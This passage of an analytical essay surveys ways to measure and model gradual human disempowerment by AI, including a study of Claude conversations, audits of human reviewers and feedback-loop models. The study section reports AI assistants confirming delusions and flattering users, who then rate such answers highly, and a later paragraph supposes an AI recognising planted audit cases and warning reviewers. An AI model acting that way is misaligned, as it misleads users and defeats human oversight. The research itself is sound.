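For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the shares of widely consumed content created mainly by people and by AI. This would show whether human writers and musicians were disappearing from what most people read and hear. The measure has to weight each work by its audience, because culture would change little if AI made 90 per cent of all songs but nobody played them.

No regular series of this kind seems to exist. Platforms know how many people watched something, but often not how it was made, and authorship is becoming harder to assign. *Who's in Charge?* mentions a statistical analysis of the language in House of Commons speeches, which concluded that members were almost certainly using ChatGPT to write some of them. A member who reads out such a speech is recorded as its author, but whether she has lost influence depends on whether the speech expresses her views.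 The same paper cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed.

A count of human-made works would also leave out AI's influence over which works people see. If people wrote every article but AI systems chose which ones each reader saw, the human share would still be 100 per cent.

The other cultural indicator is how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are. Friends and partners pass on opinions and habits, so an AI that takes their place might change a culture even if it publishes nothing. Surveys can measure how common these relationships are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*'s median forecast was that 15 per cent of US adults would use AI for companionship daily by 2030, two and a half times the 2025 level. Depth is much harder to measure, and even with both measurements,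 researchers couldn't tell whether the AI had replaced other people or helped a shy person meet them.

Indirect signs can be just as ambiguous. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in August 2025 that he had once suggested tracking rates of sexually transmitted diseases. A steep fall could mean that people had become too isolated to meet, or that there had been a breakthrough in public health.

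### The state

Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law. Statutes are public, so anyone can count their words, exceptions and cross-references, including in laws passed decades before AI. A sharp rise after legislators started drafting with AI would be a warning. But legislatures wrote plenty of unreadable tax law without AI, and AI can explain statutes to people who can't afford a lawyer. Complexity would also miss the simplest kind of delegation, because a law ordering an agency to set all benefits with an approved AI system could be one clear sentence.

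AI's part in drafting and enforcing law is a more direct indicator. Analysing style can detect some AI drafting, as with the parliamentary speeches, at least until writers learn to remove the telltale phrases. Enforcement probably matters more, because it includes choosing which tax returns to audit and which visa applications to refuse. The agencies hold the records of these decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also want to cover security services, which have strong reasons to keep their records secret.

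Measures of human influence would also track how well traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. Political scientists can compare what voters want with what governments do, and the V-Dem project rates how democratic each country is. Both methods should detect a government that ignores its voters, but a government that used AI to change what its voters want could score well on both.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

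The largest body of direct evidence is about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud looked for signs that everyday conversations with Claude could leave people less able to understand their situation or act on their own values.

Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or, short of time, she might have it write her public comment and then send a comment that misstates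 her position.

The definition takes a person's circumstances as given, so even a prisoner can be empowered if he sees his situation clearly and acts on his values. The driver in the previous section who forgot her way around the city might count as having lost nothing, because losing a skill matters only if the person needed it to perceive, judge or act well.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which they explain using the example of a doctor. A doctor has this potential because they control a patient's access to medicine and shape the patient's understanding of the illness. Whether the patient is worse off depends on what the doctor does with that position. The study's main rates are therefore rates of risky conversations, some of which may have done no harm.

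The sample came from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations that had little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential:

- Reality distortion is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information.
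- Value judgment distortion is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI.
- Action distortion is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

Opus also rated four amplifying factors that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and treatment of it as an authority. Finally, an automated tool grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's private messages.

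The researchers checked the classifier against human ratings, and over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a weak test, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also removed roughly a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe signs, which makes the rates slightly too low.

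Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
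| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

At most about 1.9 per cent of conversations had moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, and the share is lower if some conversations had more than one kind. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The last row of the table deserves little weight because severe cases outnumber moderate ones there, and because the classifier also flagged conversations in which users made the AI call *them* master, the reverse of what it was meant to detect.

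Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. The AI rarely invented falsehoods. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users asked it to confirm what they already suspected, it agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. In cases of action distortion, the AI typically wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users appeared to send them word for word.

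Some transcripts contained evidence of actual disempowerment, not just the potential for it. There were signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions that did not fit the user's values in 0.018 per cent. There was no such evidence for value judgments. These figures are probably too low because someone who regrets sending a message, for example, may never tell the AI.

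The team analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a new model alone would have caused a sudden jump. A change of topics cannot explain the whole increase either, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

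But the mix of people who leave ratings, and their reasons for leaving them, may have changed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about the AI failing at a task. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the potentially disempowering share rises from 2 per cent to 3.3 per cent. Sharma and colleagues seem right not to attribute the increase to any single cause.

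For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings stayed above average when a user had adopted false beliefs, presumably because someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the AI helped to uncover it. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer. Still, the pattern is a reason for developers to be careful about training on such ratings.

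The study can't show whether people are losing collective influence. Sharma and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A citizen who correctly believes that her vote no longer matters, and spends her time on things she values, counts as empowered in her situation. The same could be true of everyone in the comfortable population of the previous section, where AI settles all questions of law, investment and defence. Conversely, people could get terrible advice about their relationships while employers and governments needed them as much as ever.

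Rating conversations one at a time can also miss small effects that all push in the same direction. Suppose an assistant discusses a two-candidate election with 10 million voters and persuades one in a hundred to switch from candidate A to candidate B. A careful reader might find nothing wrong with any single conversation, yet 100,000 voters would have switched, moving the margin by 200,000 votes. Severe distortions in unrelated directions could affect more people's lives without changing the election result.

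The data cover one company's consumer product, and the researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. They have published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could run the same analysis. Comparable figures on individual users across several assistants look achievable within a few years, but figures on ministries and company boards would require different data.

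### Checking whether people still decide

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. An interviewer could ask about things that usage logs don't record, such as when a loan officer last overruled the system, what happened to her afterwards, and whether she could still do the work without it. But interviews miss effects that people haven't noticed, as with the users who held false beliefs and rated their conversations highly.

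The post also proposes treating people as more disempowered if they become less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. Researchers could show the loan officer 100 applications, ask her which ones the system will refuse, and repeat the test each year. If her accuracy fell from 90 to 60 per cent, she would understand the system she supervises less and less. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk on keeping people able to control and intervene in the work around them, describes a similar problem in software, where people could struggle to keep track of many AI agents working on the same code. However, people can predict a system's behaviour without being able to control it, as a prisoner may know exactly what the guards will do next.

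A more direct test of control is to plant cases that a human reviewer ought to reject and see whether she approves them. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto the X-rays of real luggage.

A reviewer's approval rate alone does not show how much influence she has. Suppose she approves 990 of 1,000 benefit decisions that an AI system has made. If the system made ten mistakes and she rejected exactly those, she is an excellent reviewer. If it made 100 mistakes and she rejected ten of them, she missed the other 90. Her approval rate is 99 per cent in both cases. An auditor can distinguish between them by adding 50 decisions known to be wrong, because a careful reviewer might reject 45 of these and a careless one five. Catching 45 would put her true detection rate between about 79 and 96 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether her approval is a formality.

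A commenter on the post supports the idea but points out that such tests tend to cover failures that people already expect and can easily define. The tests also overlook an institution's incentives. A reviewer might spot a bad decision and say nothing because raising it would make her employer liable, or she might report it and wait months for a response. The test should therefore follow a rejected case until somebody corrects it. Auditors also need a way to stop planted decisions before they affect a real person.

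A reviewer can pass all these tests and still be unable to work without the system. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the human make-up of their decisive coalitions and also assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital could run one department for a day without its AI tools, much as some organisations practise for a power cut, and record which tasks the staff could no longer do. This would help show whether people could still regain lost influence.

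A bank, hospital or benefits office could try most of these methods within months, and the results would be easy to interpret for that office. Applying them to a whole economy is harder, because someone would have to choose which offices to test and how to combine the results.

### Attempts at an index

An index combines many indicators into one score or a small set of scores. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), argue that a good index can change policy, as the Human Development Index did by drawing attention to more than income and growth. Their own index is still a concept. They follow a ten-step handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and concentrate on the first step, developing a theoretical framework. Later steps include selecting data, handling missing data, weighting the indicators and presenting the results.

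The index would cover groups including technology companies, researchers and civil society. For each group, it would describe the basis of the group's power, how the group uses that power, and the power's scope and degree. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators through a process based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

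Such an index could be very useful for spotting a small human elite, since it compares groups of people. It would be less useful for telling whether people in general are losing power to AI, because Kim and colleagues deliberately exclude the power of algorithms themselves. They also limit the index to power that one actor exercises over another, so it would mostly miss the power of a union whose employer always settles before a strike. Proponents of the thesis expect AI to take away workers' ability to strike.

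*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, directly addresses gradual disempowerment by gathering recent news and indicators of AI's influence over important functions in society. But AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking. For example, a small town that uses AI to negotiate with a mining company might gain more say over the mine.

The planned Gradual Disempowerment Index would rely on forecasts. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working on it with Kulveit and others. They wanted concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters could bet on, so that people could disagree with the thesis without having to write a paper. Duvenaud expected this to be hard because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it. As of December 2026, the index does not seem to have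 appeared. Metaculus lists three indexes, which cover how fast AI spreads through society, readiness for AGI by 2030, and threats to US democracy.

A disempowerment index might work like Metaculus's democracy index. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, forecasters estimate the probability of specific events, and the index rises when these probabilities do. For example, they put the chance of a party keeping an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026 at 3.5 per cent. Anyone can see the questions, and no small panel of experts controls the answers. Astral Codex Ten counted 153 questions, while Metaculus's own list shows 40. If the set of questions changes, the index may move even when the threat to democracy has not changed.

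Forecasts also measure what people expect, and they can be badly wrong about AI. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about a year after the forecast. This suggests that the panel expected slower progress than occurred, although one early success does not refute a probability of 60 per cent.

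### Weights, gaps and targets

Anyone who builds an index of human influence has to decide how much weight to give each part. Suppose country A scores 80 for human influence in the economy and 40 each in culture and the state, while country B scores 50 in all three. With equal weights, A is ahead by 53 to 50. If the economy gets 20% of the weight and culture and the state get 40% each, B is ahead by 50 to 48. The ranking therefore depends on a judgment about how much each system matters.

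An average can also hide the near-total loss of human influence over one system. A country with scores of 90, 90 and 1 averages about 60. Multiplying the scores and taking the cube root gives about 20, which seems more sensible if losing one system endangers the others. Publishing the separate scores avoids part of the problem, and Kim and colleagues warn against reducing power to one number. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong influence), and likewise note that a single value doesn't show who holds the influence or which decisions people can still contest.

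The omissions from an index may be a bigger problem than the weights it assigns. Data on money and headcounts are easy to collect, but nobody has a good measure of whether citizens can still organise or whether their wishes are their own. An index that used only the easily collected data would give these factors a weight of zero, even though nobody had decided that they don't matter. Interviews and expert judgments can fill some of the gap, but they are less precise.

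Duvenaud described a way to avoid choosing indicators in advance. He and several others, including Alec Radford, a co-creator of the GPT models, were training language models only on text from before a given date, such as 1930. If such a model could forecast newspaper headlines from 1940 reasonably well, researchers could use the same method with a current model to forecast headlines ten years ahead. Those headlines could mention changes that nobody had thought to measure. But later knowledge keeps leaking into the old texts, and Duvenaud agrees that the future may be harder to predict than the past was. Even if the forecasts were perfect, someone would still have to judge whether a headline described a loss of influence.

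Goodhart's law is a further problem for any measure that people can gain from manipulating. If a regulator rewarded companies for having a person sign off on each important decision, companies could hire people to click "approve", and the measured human share would reach 100 per cent. Duvenaud expects people to try hardest to manipulate the measures that others care about most. He predicts that if a law guaranteed humans at least 10 per cent of GDP, hybrids of people and AI would claim to be human, and if they won that argument, most of the guaranteed share might go to them.

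Planted cases are harder to game than most measures, because the obvious way for a reviewer to score well is to catch bad decisions, which is what the regulator wants. They stop working if reviewers learn to recognise them, or if an AI system does and warns the reviewer. Auditors would have to keep changing the cases and draw many of them from real mistakes.

Governments could manipulate an index too, or withhold data. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes an index of the risk that AI poses to democracy in different countries. Its builders count only the indicators available for each country and do not penalise missing data. Suppose a country has risk scores of 20, 30 and 90, which average 47. If it stops publishing the data behind the 90, its average drops to 25. Treating missing data as a bad sign would remove the incentive to withhold it, but would also penalise poor countries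 that cannot afford to collect it.

Independent researchers can analyse statutes and parliamentary speeches, survey citizens and interview former officials without a government's permission. Tests inside a tax office or police force need access, which a parliament, court or national auditor might be able to demand. A government that wanted to hide its reliance on AI would have most reason to refuse such tests in enforcement and security, where losing influence could harm people most.

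## Which feedback loops matter most

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one societal system to cause losses in others. How far this goes depends on feedback loops, chains of cause and effect that lead back to where they began. If losing economic influence reduces people's political influence, and losing political influence then further reduces their economic influence, a small initial loss grows. Researchers have described several loops of this kind, but nobody seems to have estimated how strong any of them is.

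### Five candidate loops

In the simplest loop, an AI company makes large profits by automating office work and spends some of them on lobbying and election campaigns. Lawmakers then tax AI more lightly than wages, or stop requiring a doctor to sign off on each diagnosis. Automation becomes cheaper or easier, and the company's profits rise again. The loop is plausible because older industries have also used their profits to influence politics. But it can break if lawmakers refuse changes that would make them unpopular, or if companies with different interests spend against each other.

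Expectations can create another feedback loop. Students considering radiology have to guess what the job will look like in ten years. If many of them expect AI to take it over, they train for something else, even if their forecast is wrong. Hospitals then have too few radiologists and buy AI to fill the gap, which discourages the next year's students. A shortage normally corrects itself because employers raise pay and more people train, so the loop starts only if hospitals can buy a working AI system sooner than new radiologists can finish training.

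The culture loop has more links. AI changes what people want, they vote differently, and the governments they elect let AI do more. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes three roles in which AI could replace people and so start this process: making culture, choosing what spreads, and helping others talk through their beliefs. AI output also becomes training data for later AI. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile persona called Sydney. Users sought it out, journalists wrote about it, and researchers later found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave the same way. The behaviour may have spread to those models through public text. The Sydney case is evidence for only a small part of the loop, because an AI that can imitate Sydney on request has not necessarily changed what anyone values.

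In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) gives a reason culture could become more dangerous later. Until now, a culture had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, to survive. If AI does the work, a culture that ruins its members can keep spreading.

Delegating decisions to AI can also lead to more delegation. Suppose a benefits office lets AI decide the simple cases. Its staff see fewer cases and become worse at judging them. The AI then performs better relative to the staff, so the office hands over harder cases too. After some years, nobody there can check the system's decisions or do without it.

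The remaining loop is rivalry between states. One country automates its arms production, its rival fears falling behind and does the same, and both then have a reason to go further. *Technological change and the international system*, a study covering the past two hundred years, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. It also linked government policies promoting adoption to worries about international competition. This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, but not that adoption weakens ordinary people.

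In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud argued that competition between countries helped democracy spread, because a state whose people had schooling and a say in politics could fight better and produce more than its rivals. If armies and economies stop needing citizens, the same competition could reduce human influence. That reversal would happen at some point during automation, and researchers cannot tell when from the two centuries of data that precede it.

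A treaty or world government that ended this rivalry would not stop the benefits office from losing its skills. Douglas argues more generally that society already contains many patterns that tend to gain influence, and that they can do so even without competitive pressure. A world government would also have internal competition, including coalition building, flattery and vote-buying. He thinks many of the dangers would be much weaker, though some would remain, if AI delegates, systems that each act for a particular person or group, could strike every worthwhile bargain without friction.

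### How strong a loop has to be

The strength of a loop can be expressed as its loop gain: how much of an initial change comes back after one trip round. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the idea. Suppose each point of economic influence that people lose costs them *k*₁ points of political influence, and each point of political influence they lose costs them *k*₂ points of economic influence. An initial loss of one economic point comes back as a further loss of *k*₁*k*₂ points, so *k*₁*k*₂ is the loop gain. The next trip adds the square of that amount, and so on:

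$$1+k_1k_2+(k_1k_2)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k_1k_2}$$

This formula holds if the gain is below 1. At 1 or more, each trip around the loop adds at least as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. In practice, the losses would continue until people had no influence left or something else changed.

People may also respond to a loss by winning some of it back, for instance through a new law. If they recover 0.3 points on each trip for every point lost, the net gain falls by 0.3:

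| *k*₁ | *k*₂ | Correction | Net loop gain | Total economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.10 | No limit |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 5.0 |

Someone who expects a total loss of 1.25 points and someone who expects a runaway loss can therefore agree on every link in the loop but disagree about the values of *k*₁ and *k*₂, which nobody has estimated. Even excellent estimates might not settle the disagreement. If researchers showed that both values lay between 0.8 and 1.0, the total loss could still be anything from 2.8 points upwards.

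The more links a feedback loop has, the stronger each link must be for the loop to have a large effect. If the culture loop has five links and each passes on 80% of the change it receives, the loop's gain is only 0.33, so an initial loss grows by about half. But a link can also amplify a change, as when a small shift in votes gives a different party control of parliament.

Loops can also be more dangerous together than any of them looks alone. Suppose each point lost in the economy, the state or culture causes a loss of 0.4 points in each of the other two. If only two of the systems are connected, 0.16 of a loss returns after each trip around the loop, and an initial economic loss of 1 grows to about 1.2. With all three connected, it grows to about 2.1. If the links were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the loss would grow without limit, although only 0.25 of it would return through any one pair, so researchers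 who studied the loops one at a time could conclude that all of them were harmless.

This arithmetic leaves out how long each trip around the loop takes. With a gain of 0.81, about 90 per cent of the total loss has occurred after ten trips. If each trip takes four years because it involves an election, ten trips take 40 years, which leaves plenty of time to respond. A firm might complete ten trips through the delegation loop in only a few years.

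### Two attempts to model a loop

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model a loop in the economy. Doing a task produces data about how to do it, as when a law firm's old cases become training material. The data make AI better at the task, so firms use it more, and the extra output produces more data. In the simplest version, the productivity of machines at task *i* is

$$\psi_i=f_iD_i^{\eta}$$

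where *D* is the amount of data, *f* is how useful data are for that task, and η is between 0 and 1, so that each extra piece of data helps less than the last. With η = 0.5, for example, four times the data doubles productivity. Firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than people.

Whether automation eventually becomes complete depends on η and on σ, which measures how readily the economy can substitute one task's output for another's. If learning in each task draws only on that task's data, automation becomes complete in the long run when σ is at most 1/η, but can stop partway when σ is higher. For η = 0.5, the threshold is σ = 2.

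If extra software cannot make up for a lack of legal advice, the economy has to keep producing legal advice, which generates the data eventually used to automate it. If one can easily substitute for the other, investment goes to software, which machines already produce well, and lawyers keep their jobs. Wages rise at first and then stagnate under full automation, but they keep growing under partial automation.

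In this version, whether people keep a lasting role depends on the parameters chosen. But if data from one task also help with others, and such links connect the whole economy, full automation follows for any σ and η. The crucial question is then how well AI transfers learning between tasks, which Farboodi and colleagues say computer scientists fiercely debate.

Unless the capital stock grows, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For example, the share might halve between year 10 and year 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. People keep doing some tasks that machines could do, because human labour is cheaper for those tasks. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, their model produces explosive growth but stagnant long-run wages. This would be relative disempowerment, at least in the economy.

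The model leaves out politics, such as workers refusing to let employers record them or voters taxing the machines. It can therefore help estimate one economic feedback loop, but not how much influence people would lose overall.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (March 2026), Sahoo models the loss of capacity in government. AI systems built to attract attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers. Officials keep reacting to crises, their long-term planning staff leave or do other work, and the government delegates more to AI because it can do less itself. The central equation is

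$$C_{t+1}=C_t(1-\delta D_t-\alpha U_t)$$

*C* is the human capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations, *D* is the share of decisions delegated, and *U* is 1 when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. A government that delegated every decision and never used its capacity would lose 17 per cent of that capacity each year, and half of it in less than four years.

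With these rates, Sahoo finds that governments pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Lower rates of 0.03 and 0.02 delay it to 40 to 50 years, and higher rates of 0.15 for both bring it forward to 8 to 12 years. All three versions reach the threshold, which Sahoo treats as a sign of robustness. However, the term in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise, and anything that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage will eventually fall below any threshold. The decline therefore follows from the form of the equation and the timing from the chosen rates, rather than from evidence about governments.

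Suppose a government starts with 100 units of capacity, loses 17 per cent of what remains each year, and rebuilds 10 units a year by hiring and training. Its capacity would settle at about 59 units. Without the rebuilding, it would fall towards zero. The two sides disagree about whether governments would pay for this rebuilding. Sahoo argues that they would not, because crises and AI systems would compete for the money.

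The evidence for the rates is also weak. Sahoo takes them from research on outsourcing, privatisation and the loss of unused skills, but one of the works cited for skill loss is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. To test the model, Sahoo classifies US federal spending and finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Sahoo reports this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which cannot be right because the government spent over $2 trillion in 2007. Even if the dollar figures are correct, governments could not delegate much to AI for most of that period.

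Sahoo acknowledges that a proper test would need decades of data from many institutions. That rules out an answer within three years, but an agency could start recording some of the proposed indicators in that time, such as how often its officials challenge AI recommendations and how long its planning specialists stay.

### Evidence on single links

Testing one link is much easier than testing a whole loop. Interviews may be little use for studying the culture loop, since Sahoo argues that people whose wishes have changed may not feel any loss. An experiment can avoid this problem by comparing people who encountered an influence with people who did not.

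In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, an opinionated writing assistant shifted the views people expressed. This is evidence for the start of the loop, but it does not show whether the new views last or change anyone's vote. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) that bears on how easily AI could replace human company. The robots in the study could not speak, but children who had them at home formed strong bonds with them within days and drew a sense of security from them while separated from their mothers.

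A child can be fond of a silent robot without picking up any opinions from it. To test whether AI assistants change their users' opinions, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to assistants with different political slants and compare how their views had changed a year later.

Sahoo goes further, claiming that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political debate and shifted election results. If so, the link from culture to politics is already strong. But Sahoo cites only one work, from 2014, and doesn't give the size of the effect, which is needed to estimate loop gain. Slower changes, such as in what people find meaningful or whom they trust, are even harder to study because an experiment that changed thousands of people's values for years would be unethical.

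In the money loop, it is hard to tell whether money from AI companies changes how lawmakers vote, because the companies may fund lawmakers who already agree with them. Researchers could compare places where an industry-backed candidate narrowly won with places where one narrowly lost, since chance largely decides such close races. That would show what the industry gains when its candidates take office, but not what it gains from lobbying. Lobbying would need separate estimates, since it may work better on technical rules that few voters follow than on subjects in the news.

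It is just as uncertain how strongly people's resistance counteracts the spread of AI. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and union bargaining over its use, but judges that current protests are not large enough to halt its spread. They may still have slowed it or changed where firms use AI, but a list of protests is not enough to determine by how much.

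### The case for stronger brakes

Jedlička argues that the main gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out several forces that could slow or redirect the process. People act on what they expect from a technology, so if enough of them believed a prediction of disempowerment, they could prevent it. Those who stand to lose can organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they struck in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. People also tend to resist when they feel something is taking away their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

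Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues describe, because countries may take different paths. He suggests that the European Union's labour protections and social security might soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party could control deployment more tightly. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to change how AI develops.

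A proponent can reply that resistance depends on the leverage that people are losing. The writers' strike worked because studios needed writers, so it is weak evidence of what people could do once employers no longer needed them. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades. He also expects people whose living depends on AI to form a bloc that defends it.

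Differences between countries protect people only if cautious countries can stay cautious. If their rivals gain a large military or economic advantage from automation, the rivalry loop will push them to automate too. Some may have enough wealth or powerful enough allies to resist, but nobody knows how many.

Jedlička is right that a model of disempowerment should include resistance, and the table above shows how much difference even a moderate amount can make. But he does not estimate how strong resistance would be, and he leaves the question of when each force would be decisive to future research. Proponents have not shown that resistance would weaken faster than the danger grows. The national differences Jedlička describes could help with both questions. If two similar countries adopt different rules on automation in the same industry, researchers can compare what happens to workers' bargaining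 power and to the industry's influence on later laws.

### When a loss becomes permanent

In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025) suggest why humanity might fail to stop a process that was clearly going wrong. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and each success makes the next one easier.

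One account distinguishes three capacities that a group needs to deal with a problem: noticing it and working out what to do, carrying out the response, and cooperating on it. AI could weaken each of these. Citizens might learn about automation mainly from AI systems biased in its favour, a ministry might no longer have staff who could run a programme without AI, and distrust might keep the people who saw the problem from working together. Damage to any of these capacities usually weakens the response to other threats too, so a society might fall to something it would once have handled easily.

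The examples Douglas and Cotton-Barratt use, including HIV and cults, are mostly cases in which the spiral did great damage. They make the mechanism easy to recognise but do not show how often the spiral runs out of control. Most infections do not destroy the immune system, and many people leave cults. To estimate the frequency, someone would have to collect cases in which a threat began to weaken its opponents and count how many of those opponents recovered. Historians could start now, though they would have to decide which cases resemble AI.

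A spiral can create a threshold even if nothing changes suddenly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loop gain is 1.2 before any correction. People's correction subtracts 0.5 from the gain while they have all their influence, and shrinks in proportion to the influence they have left. The net gain starts at 0.7, so small losses die out. When people have 40 per cent of their influence left, the correction is only 0.2 and the net gain reaches 1. Below that point, each loss leads to a larger one.

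People would still have considerable influence when they crossed this threshold, but not enough to contain the problem. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt argue more generally that the critical threshold usually comes well before the final collapse, because the power needed to contain the problem keeps growing while the power available shrinks.

Here, a loss is irreversible if the earlier state does not return when the cause of the loss goes away. Suppose a firm's employees process claims for $70 each, and the firm replaces them with AI once AI costs less. If the price of AI later rises to $90, the firm still keeps it, because recruiting and training new staff would add $30 to the cost of each claim. The firm would return to human staff only if AI cost more than $100. At any AI price between $70 and $100, whether a firm uses people or AI therefore depends on whether it has already automated.

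Lost skills are one possible cause of irreversibility. Organisations can disappear too, and a dissolved union is harder to revive than an existing one is to maintain. The people who gained from a change may be able to block its reversal. In the extreme case, as in Moon and Boudreaux's end state, a single coalition decides everything and nobody outside it can order a reversal. Sahoo adds that governments might build the values of 2026 into their AI systems, and that by 2050 citizens might have changed their minds but lost the capacity to change the systems. People might also lose the wish to go back, which would make a reversal unlikely even if it were easy.

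Most of these losses can be reversed with enough effort, and an outsider can sometimes provide it. For example, a national government can send police to a city that a gang controls. If people lost influence everywhere at once, they would have no outsider to turn to.

The threshold is hard to find in advance, partly because its position is sensitive to quantities that nobody can measure well. In the spiral example, people would reach it with 33 per cent of their influence left if the correction started at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and with 67 per cent left if it started at 0.3. Delays also make the threshold harder to detect. A ministry that stops training specialists will still have experienced staff for years, so its performance may look fine after that decision has made its failure inevitable. And because humanity will go through this transition only once, researchers cannot compare many societies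 that crossed the threshold with many that did not.

A system that takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances may be approaching a threshold, because disturbances fade more slowly as loop gain rises. With a gain of 0.2, less than 1 per cent of a small disturbance is left after three trips around the loop, but with a gain of 0.95 that takes about 90 trips. Auditors could look for this possible warning sign by recording how long agencies take to restore proper human review each time an inspection finds that it has lapsed, and checking whether that time grows over the years. But the sign works only if the system approaches the threshold slowly. If a new generation of AI could suddenly replace most of an agency's reviewers, the agency might cross the threshold between one inspection and the next.

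## Whether aligned AI systems would be enough

Some critics doubt that humanity would come close to such a threshold if every AI system did what its user wanted. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in comments on the announcement of Kulveit and colleagues' paper that people would ask their AI systems where society was heading and, if they disliked the answer, tell the systems to help change it. He made this objection conditional on a low "alignment tax", the speed or ability lost by making AI do what its user wants.

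### The argument from ownership

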